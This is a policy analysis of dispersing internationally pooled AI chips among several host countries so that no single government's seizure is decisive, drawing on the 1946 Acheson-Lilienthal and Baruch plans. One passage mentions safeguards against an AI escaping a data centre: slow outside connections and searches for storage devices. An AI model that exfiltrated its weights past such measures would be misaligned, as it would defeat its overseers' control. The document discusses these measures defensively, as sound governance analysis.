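# Spreading pooled AI compute across several host countries so that no single seizure is decisive

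## Why pooled AI chips create a seizure problem

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would bring most of the world's AI chips into declared data centres, where foreign inspectors could check what the chips are used for. Chips under such an arrangement are *pooled compute*, whoever owns them, and the country where a pooled data centre is located is its *host state*. Pooling makes secret cheating much harder, but it leaves the chips within reach of the host's police and army. A government that wanted to break the agreement could expel the inspectors and take physical control of the chips, an act known here as a *seizure*.

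One answer is to disperse the pool among several countries and sites, so that no single seizure gives the seizer a decisive lead. The idea goes back to 1946, when American advisers proposed distributing atomic plants among nations for the same reason. Hardly anyone has worked it out in detail for AI chips. Work on AI agreements has focused on finding the chips and checking their use, and much less on which countries host them.

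### What the chips do and how to count them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Prominent examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes such chips as the most important physical input to both training and running models. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, using large amounts of data. Developers split this work among thousands of chips because it would take lifetimes on a handful. The same chips can then run the finished model, and more chips can run more copies at once. Researchers also need chips for the experiments that lead to the next model, so the total stock of chips matters as well as the size of any one training run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*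 data track that stock.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of speed equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Analysts can use it to add up the computing power of different kinds of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e, or about 2.5 H100e per chip.

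*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that 16 H100s would need about two years for a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The estimate assumes 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' speed, and chips that reach half of their theoretical peak. These two adjustments cancel, so each H100 delivers about 10<sup>15</sup> useful FLOP a second. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is small by current standards. Epoch AI put the largest run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and found that the training compute of leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

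The table applies the same calculation to larger groups of chips. Only the two-year figure comes from a source; the other entries are illustrative calculations. They are also best cases for whoever holds the chips, because they assume that every chip works on one job with no loss of efficiency.

| Chips | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time for 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 2 years | about 1,000 years |
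| 100,000 H100e | about 3 hours | about 2 months |
| 1,000,000 H100e | about 17 minutes | about 6 days |

### Two plans to gather the chips

A November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contains the full text of a draft agreement. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to do so safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are.

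Article V of the draft covers every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, whether the chips share a building or work together over a fast network. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Each country would have 120 days to locate its covered clusters and move them into facilities that it declares to the coalition's technical body. It would also submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where these exist, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

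Under consolidation, large data centres stay where they are and remain in private hands, but their owners accept monitoring. Small clusters may have to move into a larger facility, and their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

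Under Article V, each government gathers the chips within its own jurisdiction, and no chips have to cross a border. The states with the most chips before the agreement would therefore host most of the pool after it, and they are also best able to use any chips they seize.

The other detailed proposal is Plan A, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by one of the plan's contributors, explains that the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, of which the planners expect to find 98.5%. They then move the chips to licensed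 data centres, or "whitesites", and each side may send auditors to the other side's sites. Monitoring equipment that is one or two years from being ready would show both sides what the chips are doing. Other countries could join later, and the benefits offered to them include data centres on their own territory.

The MIRI draft freezes training at a low level and lets the coalition's governing council limit how many chips the world makes each year. Under Plan A, the stock of chips keeps growing, and AI systems keep improving up to a ceiling that the two powers raise together. Both plans need consolidation to give inspectors a short list of places to watch. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress sits in large data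 centres. On that estimate, inspectors can ignore laptops and small firms' servers and still see nearly all of it.

Pooling chips in a few places can also put them under the control of a few governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that centralising compute reduces the number of states whose participation is crucial. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes a similar point about manufacturing. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system needs the consent of fewer players. Needing fewer parties is a clear advantage for diplomats, but when fewer governments hold the chips, each has more of them to seize.

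### What inspectors can and cannot do

Verification, as Scher and Thiergart define it, gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. In the simplest form, inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras so that no chip can be removed unnoticed. The MIRI draft adds measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and has inspectors rerun some declared jobs to check that the declarations were true. These measures work against a host that wants to appear compliant. If the host instead sends soldiers to remove the inspectors, the inspectors can raise the alarm within minutes, but the host keeps the chips.

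Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. The coalition would respond to those with diplomatic pressure, sanctions and, at the extreme, action to disrupt the offender's project. Such measures take time. The *response time* is the interval between a seizure and the moment when other states can stop or offset the use of the seized chips, and a seizer needs only to finish its project within that time. Scher and colleagues also raise the objection that keeping AI chips at all may leave too little time to respond. If the world dismantled its chips and chip factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them, whereas a country with working data centres could start at once. They still choose to keep the chips for their safe uses, and rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce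 the agreement.

Whether that trust is reasonable depends largely on how much a seizer can do in a week or two. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 critique from Forethought, warns of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves at growing speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes such an explosion about five times faster. Forethought calculates that the chips in Plan A would have multiplied about a hundredfold by 2033, so an explosion that would once have taken a year could take two weeks. Foreign governments that spent several days deciding what to do might act too late. These multipliers are guesses about something that has never happened, but it is hard to dispute that the longer Plan A succeeds, the more computing power there is to seize.

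Consolidation can also help deter seizure. Scher and colleagues point out that chips in a few known places are easier to disable as well as to watch, and that a credible threat to disable them should deter a host from seizing them. But the two most likely large hosts, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese missile attack on data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, which he thinks could easily escalate into a world war. A host that expects its rivals not to risk such a strike has less reason to fear one.

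Remote off switches would be a gentler remedy, and the MIRI draft lists them among the methods its technical body may adopt, but they are not ready. Scher and colleagues expect robust on-chip controls to need another two to five years of development, and that estimate assumes an adversary who tampers in secret and fears exposure. A government that has openly seized the chips has no need to hide its tampering, and its engineers can take the hardware apart without rushing.

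### Three ways to divide the pool

Dispersal is meant to limit how much compute is lost if a seizure happens and nobody reverses it in time. The simplest method is to set a *country cap*, the largest share of the pooled compute that may stand in one country, and a *site cap*, the largest share that may stand in one facility. Suppose the pool is one million H100e. A host that held all of it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about six days. Under a 10% country cap, the host would have 100,000 H100e and need two months, which would give everyone else much more time to respond. But a percentage cap gives less protection as the pool grows. Broadcom alone shipped two million H100e in a single quarter, and a host with 10% of a pool of 20 million H100e could finish the same run in three days.

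Another method is to recruit many hosts. With enough of them, a state that wants to seize most of the pool needs accomplices, and the states that keep to the agreement still have chips to offset the loss. Having many hosts is different from capping each host's share. One of twenty hosts could still hold 60% of the chips, and a 50% cap would allow a pool with only two hosts, each holding half.

The remaining method is to have rivals hold each other's chips. Plan A would put new American data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and new Chinese ones in a country such as Canada. Each side would then own chips that the other could seize. Forethought reports that under Plan A the United States would own 35% of computing power in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%. With data centres abroad, these shares are a poor guide to what each government could seize. An agreement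 that capped ownership but ignored location would not address the seizure problem.

All three methods still use large, declared, monitored sites, unlike the scattering that consolidation is meant to end. For illustration, a pool of 10 million H100e would fill 50 data centres of 200,000 H100e each, all far too big to hide. The same pool split into clusters of 16 would occupy 625,000 places, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues.

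Scher and Thiergart warn that a state might also cheat by linking many small clusters of around 5,000 chips for one large prohibited training run. So far this has been hard to do at scale. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reported in July 2026 that the largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1% of the size of a leading model's. That gap may narrow, and inspectors would rather not depend on it.

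The MIRI draft already bars countries from housing chips in so many locations that monitoring all of them becomes infeasible, and it lets the technical body order further consolidation. It gives no maximum or minimum number of locations. Inspectors could therefore keep asking for fewer and larger sites, so adding dispersal to the draft would require a limit on how much consolidation they can demand.

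## The 1946 plan to distribute atomic plants among nations

At the start of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government did not expect that to last. The new United Nations had just set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose a system of international control, and the State Department needed a plan to present to it. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired a committee that gave the technical work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, led them. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, names the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, another of the five, as the main author of their text.

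The idea of dispersing dangerous facilities to guard against seizure comes from *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946). The consultants wanted a *strategic balance* among nations, with atomic plants and stockpiles distributed so that a country that seized those on its own territory would gain no advantage over the rest.

### Why the plants had to be in several countries

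The consultants first considered leaving atomic plants in national hands and sending inspectors to watch them. They rejected this because uranium goes through most of the same steps whether it is meant for a power station or a bomb. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, explains that inspectors would have had to judge what a government intended to do with a plant that was lawful in itself. The consultants doubted that any inspectorate could do this reliably. They also expected rival national programmes to create enough suspicion to wreck the agreement.

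*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, and build and operate the production plants. These plants were reactors that make plutonium and separation plants that concentrate the rare form of uranium used in bombs. Governments and companies could still run research reactors and other safe installations under licence, but a uranium mine or production plant in national hands would be illegal whatever its purpose. The report pointed out that it is far easier to find a banned operation than to show that a lawful one is being misused.

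But the authority would have no territory of its own, so each plant would still be within reach of some government's army. The consultants did not think the authority could defend a plant by force against its host country. They wrote that a United Nations guard might be desirable but could be "little more than a token".

The real protection would come from similar plants and stockpiles in other countries. Suppose countries A, B and C each host a reactor and a stockpile, and A seizes the ones on its territory. B and C can then take over theirs. A has a head start equal to the time B and C took to react, but it has no monopoly. The consultants expected other countries to respond this way. In the chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on the transition to international control, they counted on the United States having time to prepare for atomic war if it took over the plants within its reach.

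Strategic balance would therefore not save the international system once a seizure had begun. It was meant to ensure that, if the system collapsed, the major powers would start the arms race from roughly the same position, so each would have less reason to move first. It was also more practical than collective punishment, because B and C would not need anyone's permission to act. Countries without plants would gain much less, because they would have to rely on a friendly host.

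The consultants thought the authority's charter would probably need a systematic plan for where to put its plants and property. Production reactors give off a great deal of heat, so countries short of coal or water power would want them for electricity. But the consultants made security the deciding factor in choosing host countries. A chosen host could then decide where within its borders the plant would be most useful and buy the power from the authority. The consultants suggested taking competitive bids from interested countries for the safer power plants, which would run on fuel unsuitable for bombs.

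The Acheson-Lilienthal report's passages on location set no maximum share for one country and no minimum number of hosts, leaving those numbers to the negotiators. The report was clear, however, that the world was far from a balance. The main production plants, at Hanford and Oak Ridge, and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos were all in the United States. Other countries could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret programmes of their own.

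### What would make a seizure slow and visible

Similar plants in other countries would be of little use if the first country to seize its own could have an arsenal within days. The consultants therefore attached several conditions to the plan:

- Stockpiles of bomb material would be as small as sensible economics and engineering allowed.
- Where practicable, the authority would keep its material at low concentrations or *denature* it, which meant adding something that made it unsuitable for bombs but still usable as fuel.
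- Plant designs would be as little dangerous as possible. Licensed power reactors, for example, would have no provision for inserting uranium or thorium, from which an operator could make new bomb material.
- A seizure would be an unmistakable danger signal. The consultants attached great importance to signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid", because governments would need public support to respond.
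- After a seizure, the seizer would need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to have an important influence on the outcome of a war.

The balance depended on the long delay, which in turn depended on the small stocks and the safer materials and designs. For example, if the other hosts spent two weeks arguing before they responded, the seizer's lead would be only about 4% of a one-year programme.

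American military leaders were less confident. In a memorandum of January 1946, two months before the consultants finished, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the materials in atomic power plants could be turned into bombs rapidly and fairly easily. They meant ordinary national plants without the consultants' precautions, so the two views do not directly conflict. But the chiefs also thought that a relatively small number of bombs could kill millions of people and destroy much of a country's critical industry. The consultants' estimate of a year was for building an arsenal that could affect a war. A country that seized the plants might have a few bombs, and be able to threaten cities with them, well before then.

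Denaturing was the weakest of the conditions. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, said in his opening speech that the public seemed to have overestimated it as a safety measure. The UN commission would allow countries to work with denatured material only if the process proved feasible. Wu found in 1972 that nobody had yet demonstrated denaturing in practice. Without it, the delay would have depended mainly on keeping the stocks small and the plants hard to convert.

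### Location and quotas in the negotiations

President Truman appointed Baruch as the American negotiator in March 1946. The Baruch Plan, which he presented on 14 June, kept the international authority but added punishments for violators. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto over the punishments. Wu reports that Baruch's team considered the consultants' scheme merely a warning device. Lilienthal accepted the description, and both he and Acheson replied that absolute security was unattainable. The consultants had assumed that a violation would probably lead to war.

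Baruch's team discussed strategic balance with American military officers in New York that August. The Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) show that nobody at the meeting wanted the authority to make the final decision on where to put plants. Ferdinand Eberstadt, a banker on Baruch's team, thought the authority might have to seek approval from the Military Staff Committee, a UN body made up of the permanent members' military chiefs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted to limit the committee's role mainly to large plants.

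Admiral Turner did not expect the choice of countries to be difficult, because the production plants would logically go to the five permanent members of the Security Council, which were the leading industrial and military powers. Eberstadt objected that poorer countries would press hard for power plants. Turner's solution would also have put the production plants in the countries best able to exploit a seizure. A balance among five strong hosts could still deter each of them from acting alone, but it offered other countries much less protection and did not address the possibility that two of the hosts might act together.

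The officers and diplomats also considered how to distribute finished bombs. The Joint Chiefs had already dismissed a proposal to place a pool of bombs under the Security Council. They argued that no country would trust another to hold all of them, and that dividing them among several countries would give each one "ready-made surprise weapons". At the August meeting General Cabell suggested dividing the components instead, so that no country had a complete bomb and the Security Council could call in the parts when it needed them. Others objected that a great power could veto the call, and that the pool was meant for instant use, which a bomb in pieces would not allow. The chiefs' objection applies less strongly to production plants, because a country that seized a plant would still have to make the material and build the bombs.

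The UN commission adopted the main points of the location plan. According to Wu, its second report, of September 1947, proposed that the treaty set principles for distributing plants and stockpiles so that no place had a disproportionate share. The aim was to minimise the chance that a seizure would give an aggressor a military advantage. The commission agreed with the consultants that location belonged in the treaty, but it went further by denying the authority any discretion over the policy, because decisions about location affected world security.

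Quotas were another way to keep any one country's holdings small. At the August meeting John Hancock, also of Baruch's team, proposed quotas on raw materials to prevent one country from hoarding them while another ran out. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) lists quotas under both ore mining and nuclear fuel, and has an entry for a special convention on them. Soviet delegates wanted quotas to replace international ownership, so that countries would receive an equitable share of raw material and fuel without handing their plants to an international body.

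Quotas work only if someone can count the supply. Groves warned the August meeting that countries would search everywhere for uranium and learn to mine poor deposits, because it was so valuable for national security. Summerscales recounts that by the 1950s prospectors had found uranium to be much more abundant than the planners had believed, and control of the mines was no longer workable.

### Why the negotiations failed

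The Soviet Union objected to almost every part of the American plan. Andrei Gromyko, its chief negotiator, argued that an authority that could own and manage plants would interfere in countries' internal affairs. In the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he described the Baruch Plan as a kind of international trust under American control, in which American companies would do as they liked. His suspicion had some basis, since ten of the commission's twelve members regularly voted for the American position. A plant on Soviet soil under such an authority would not have looked like a Soviet asset in peacetime, although the Soviet army could have seized it in a crisis.

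Soviet negotiators accepted periodic inspections of declared plants but refused to let inspectors stay in the country permanently. They feared that disclosing the sites of their heavy and armaments industries would show American commanders what to target. They also rejected any limit on the veto. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that its drafting committee could not agree on two paragraphs that would have denied a wilful violator the protection of a veto.

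The order of disarmament and control caused as much trouble as the veto. Gromyko wanted a treaty banning atomic weapons and requiring their destruction within three months, with a system of control to follow. The Americans would give up their bombs only once effective control was working. When they objected that countries might break a simple ban, Gromyko replied that the same was true of any international agreement. Wu quotes a letter in which Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

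The commission approved its first report in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, the Baruch Plan had failed by early 1947. The commission spent another year on details, reported a deadlock in May 1948 and stopped work in 1949, the year the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb.

Both governments had reasons to let the talks fail. The Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb, and the United States was relying on its own to offset the rapid demobilisation of its army. Oppenheimer mainly blamed Soviet non-cooperation, but he also thought that Washington should have approached Moscow directly at the highest level and that it had preached openness while guarding its secrets. The main disputes were over ownership, inspection, the veto and the order of events. The talks never got far enough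 to test whether distributing the plants would deter a seizure.

### The plants during the transition

Strategic balance should have appealed to the Soviet Union, which stood to receive plants it lacked, but the balance would come only after a long transition. The authority would first survey and take control of raw materials. The transfer of American plants and the building of similar ones abroad would follow on a timetable set by the treaty. Groves told the August meeting that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped.

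During the transition, the existing production plants would still be in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that this would leave their country in a favourable position with regard to atomic weapons if the plan broke down at any point. For the Soviet Union, it meant that for several years the only country with much to seize would be the United States, which already had bombs.

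The consultants had not wanted to write about stages, but Wu describes how Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, a leading science adviser, pointed out that the United States was disbanding its army while the Soviet Union kept a large one, so giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviets stronger. Acheson wanted each stage to test whether other countries were keeping the bargain. The consultants feared that the section would imply distrust and make the plan look American instead of international, but they wrote it because they expected somebody else to do so if they refused.

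The section was deliberately vague about when the United States would hand over its plants, and American policy never became much more precise. In the letter that accompanied the report, Acheson wrote that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan or when the authority began work. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked when the existing bombs would go, and the Americans always answered that this would happen once the safeguards were effective. A firm schedule might not have satisfied the Soviets, but without one they had little reason to believe in the eventual balance. An AI agreement would begin with a similar imbalance.

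### The 1946 conditions and AI chips

Writers on AI have so far drawn mainly diplomatic lessons from the Baruch Plan. Summerscales cites a 2021 study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which concluded that states put national security ahead of cooperation and that secrecy increases mistrust. Whether strategic balance could work for AI chips is a separate question that depends on how many of the consultants' conditions chips can meet.

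The consultants rejected national plants under inspection and proposed an international authority instead. On ownership, the MIRI draft is closer to the plan they rejected. Private ownership would probably also make seizure easier, because local staff would already be running the machines when the host took them.

A foreign guard at a data centre would be a token, just as at a reactor. Similar facilities in other countries should be easier to arrange than they were in 1946, because negotiators can divide millions of chips much more finely than a handful of atomic plants. The supply of advanced chips is also easier to count than the supply of uranium, which turned up in unexpected places, because a few factories make nearly all the most advanced chips.

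Small stockpiles of chips would be harder to accept. A chip is useful for peaceful purposes only while it is installed and working, so an agreement that permits widespread use of AI must leave many usable chips in the host countries.

The nearest equivalent to denatured fuel is a chip with built-in controls that block forbidden work, but such controls are not ready, and whoever seized the chips could try to remove them. Safer plant designs are also hard to apply to AI compute, because the same chip both trains and runs models, so designers cannot just leave out the dangerous part. They could use slow connections between groups of chips to hinder large training runs, but whoever seized the chips might be able to replace those connections.

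The danger signal would be as clear as in 1946, but other governments would not have a year to act on it. A country that seized a reactor would still have had to produce plutonium, extract it and build bombs. A data centre can start a new job soon after the seizer gains control of its software and power supply, and how long the job takes depends on the number of chips. A working data centre therefore falls between the plants that the consultants wanted to distribute and the finished bombs that the Joint Chiefs did not want to distribute. If a seizer had enough chips for the two-week intelligence explosion that Forethought considers possible, a two-week delay by the other hosts would last for the whole race.

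## When a seizure would be decisive

Seizing a few hundred chips would break the agreement but gain the host very little. With several million, the host may be able to train a better model than anyone else's before foreign governments agree on a response. To decide how widely to spread a pool, negotiators need a way to tell when a seizure would be decisive, and there are two reasonable tests.

Under the *absolute test*, a seizure is decisive if the seized chips can finish a dangerous job within the response time, such as training a model that can design biological weapons or one that can take over AI research from people. Under the *relative test*, a seizure is decisive if it leaves the seizer with a commanding share of the world's usable compute. The absolute test suits a race in which the first to reach a threshold wins, while the relative test suits a longer contest in which both sides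 keep building and the one with more chips gradually pulls ahead. An OpenAI paper on international security also lists capability thresholds that "flip deterrence dynamics" separately from the resource dependencies that determine who can keep up.

Both tests depend on a number that nobody knows. The absolute test depends on how much computation the dangerous job requires, which is hard to estimate for a model that does not exist yet. The relative test depends on what share of the world's compute counts as commanding. More than half surely would, but 30% might be enough if the other 70% belonged to a dozen governments that could not work together.

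### How long a training run takes

If the dangerous job is a training run, the absolute test comes down to one division. Let *C* be the total FLOP in the run, *N* the number of chips, *p* the peak speed of each chip and *u* the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. The run then takes a time

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *p* × *u*)

Utilisation is well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose a host seizes 100,000 H100e and wants to repeat the Grok 4 run of about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second. At 40% utilisation, together they perform 4×10<sup>19</sup> useful FLOP a second and finish the run in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

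If other states could stop the project within three months, this seizure would not be decisive under the absolute test. But with the 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, the same run takes only 58 days. Negotiators who want a margin of safety should use the shorter time.

The table keeps the slower assumptions and applies them to runs of other sizes. All the times are illustrative calculations.

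| Training run | FLOP | 100,000 H100e | 1 million H100e | 10 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling in the MIRI draft | 10<sup>24</sup> | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Upper limit for most Claude models released in 2026 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5×10<sup>26</sup> | 145 days | 14 days | 35 hours |
| One guess for Anthropic's next large model | 1.5×10<sup>27</sup> | 14 months | 6 weeks | 4 days |
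| Possible US national project | 2×10<sup>29</sup> | 160 years | 16 years | 19 months |

The shortest estimated training times overstate what a seizer could do. Training takes many steps, each dependent on the one before, so beyond some point adding chips no longer shortens the run.

The second row comes from figures that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each. Many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures. A host with 100,000 H100e could train a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model in a month.

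*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out that the strongest models used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 used 3×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and that the larger model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027 would use about 1.5×10<sup>27</sup>.

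The last row is a 2025 estimate from Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, which concluded that the US government could carry out a run of 2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2027. To do so, it would have to consolidate the private sector's chips and spend as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. A large host carrying out a seizure would consolidate private chips in much the same way, but in a crisis it could use only the chips already on its territory.

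*C* also shrinks as researchers find better training methods. In the replies to backslashN, Nesov guessed that the methods that became available during 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third. If that is right, a model as good as Fable 5 would now take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP instead of 3×10<sup>26</sup>, and a host could train it in a third of the time with the same chips. Negotiators who solved the formula for a safe number of chips would have to recalculate that number regularly.

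### When the two tests disagree

A growing pool can pass the relative test but fail the absolute one, because even a small share of it can be a large amount of compute. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026), a guide to Plan A, the world has 60 billion H100e by 2034 in the plan's scenario. A host with only 1% of them would still have 600 million H100e, enough on paper to complete a run of 2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in about ten days.

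The opposite can happen in a world with few chips. Suppose an agreement has left only 150,000 H100e in existence and one host seizes 100,000 of them. The host would hold two-thirds of the world's compute but would still need 145 days to repeat the Grok 4 training run. If other states could stop it within three months, the seizure would not count as decisive under the absolute test. But if they couldn't stop it, nobody else would have enough chips to catch up.

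When a reader suggested dismantling the world's chip supply chain, the AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little strategic advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but might matter a great deal in a world that had given up its chips.

Which test deserves more weight depends on how AI progresses. If a model above some level can quickly improve itself, then once one country reaches that level, the number of chips its rivals own may not matter. If progress stays gradual, finishing a training run early gives a temporary lead, and the share of compute matters more in the long run. Since nobody knows which is right, a cautious agreement would require every host's holdings to pass both tests.

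In the relative test, "usable" also applies to both sides. If the seizer takes 20% of a pool and the other governments keep the remaining 80% under the agreement's limits while they argue, the seizer has all the compute being used for forbidden work during that time. Its share falls to 20% only when the others lift their own limits.

### What the host takes over

A host that seizes the chips also gets their buildings, cooling, power supply and the fast network that lets thousands of chips work on one job. It may also get the *weights* (stored parameter values) of trained models. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that these files can be terabytes in size but are trivial to copy for someone with unrestricted access.

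According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would guard against theft by making the data centres' outside connections so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and by having guards search people for storage devices. These precautions should stop a spy or an AI trying to escape, but they would do little against a host that controls the building, because the models are already next to the chips that run them. Owners could encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys abroad, but any model running at the moment of the seizure would be harder to protect, since the chips have to work on decrypted weights.

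The models in a seized data centre may be better than any on the market. 机器之心 reported that in November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, while its best released model scored 179.4. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, successive releases earlier that year, which was less than five points.

Stored weights could also shorten the next training run. Developers first *pretrain* a model on large amounts of text and then improve it through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss measures how well the raw model compresses text and does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss,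 yet GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scored 142.5. A later model, o3, reached 149 with only slightly lower loss. A seizer that found a strong pretrained model could therefore go straight to reinforcement learning, and *C* in the formula would cover only the remaining computation.

The host may be unable to use all the computing power it seizes. Foreign engineers may leave, and local ones may refuse to help or lack the right experience. Departing staff might damage equipment, and the chips' makers would stop sending software updates and spare parts. The share of the seized computing power that the host can use is the *usable fraction*, *f*, and the formula becomes *T* = *C* / (*f* × *N* × *p* × *u*). If a tenth of the chips no longer work and the remaining staff can keep only 60% of the others running, *f* is 0.54 and the 145-day run takes about 268 days.

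Losing spare parts would matter least in a short project. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of Plan A, one commenter guessed that most AI chips break after about five years. If a fifth of them failed each year, a host without replacements would lose only about 5% of its chips in three months. At that rate, a ten-year project would have to replace all its chips at least once.

Unlike the other obstacles, a lock on the chips reduces *f* to zero for as long as it holds. If it is never broken, the seizure achieves nothing, but if the host's engineers break it after two months, the host has lost two months and can then use the chips at full speed. It is therefore better to treat a lock as a delay added to *T* than as a permanent reduction in *f*. Robust locks do not exist yet, so the safe assumption for now is that the delay is short.

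### Using the chips for research

Instead of training, a host could also run the models it already has as automated researchers. Many copies of a model would write code, propose experiments and analyse the results to find better ways to build AI. This work could begin within days. A damaged network would also disrupt it less than a large training run, because each copy needs only a small group of chips. H100e are still a reasonable measure of the host's gain, since AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* treats them as a strong proxy for the capacity to run models as well as to train them.

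The number of copies could be very large. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave an upper bound of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist worldwide, assuming cheap models. If a host's share of agents matched its share of chips, a host with 5% of the world's compute could run up to 100 million. The number would be far smaller with the strongest models, which cost much more to run.

It is less certain how much good research the models would do. The policy institute IFP reviewed the evidence in 2026 and found the strongest signs of progress in software engineering, where the length of task that models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months. There is also some evidence that models can choose worthwhile experiments. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount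 of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. The gap is large, but the comparison covers only one problem and two people.

Evidence on the overall speed of progress is mixed. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests show its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, but independent tests by Epoch AI had found no recent speedup as of August 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

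Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real office tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. A seizer in late 2026 would therefore get a lot of fast but uneven help and would still need its own scientists to direct it. This may change, since leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all AI research and development by 2028, and IFP cites a simpler forecast of more than 99% by 2032.

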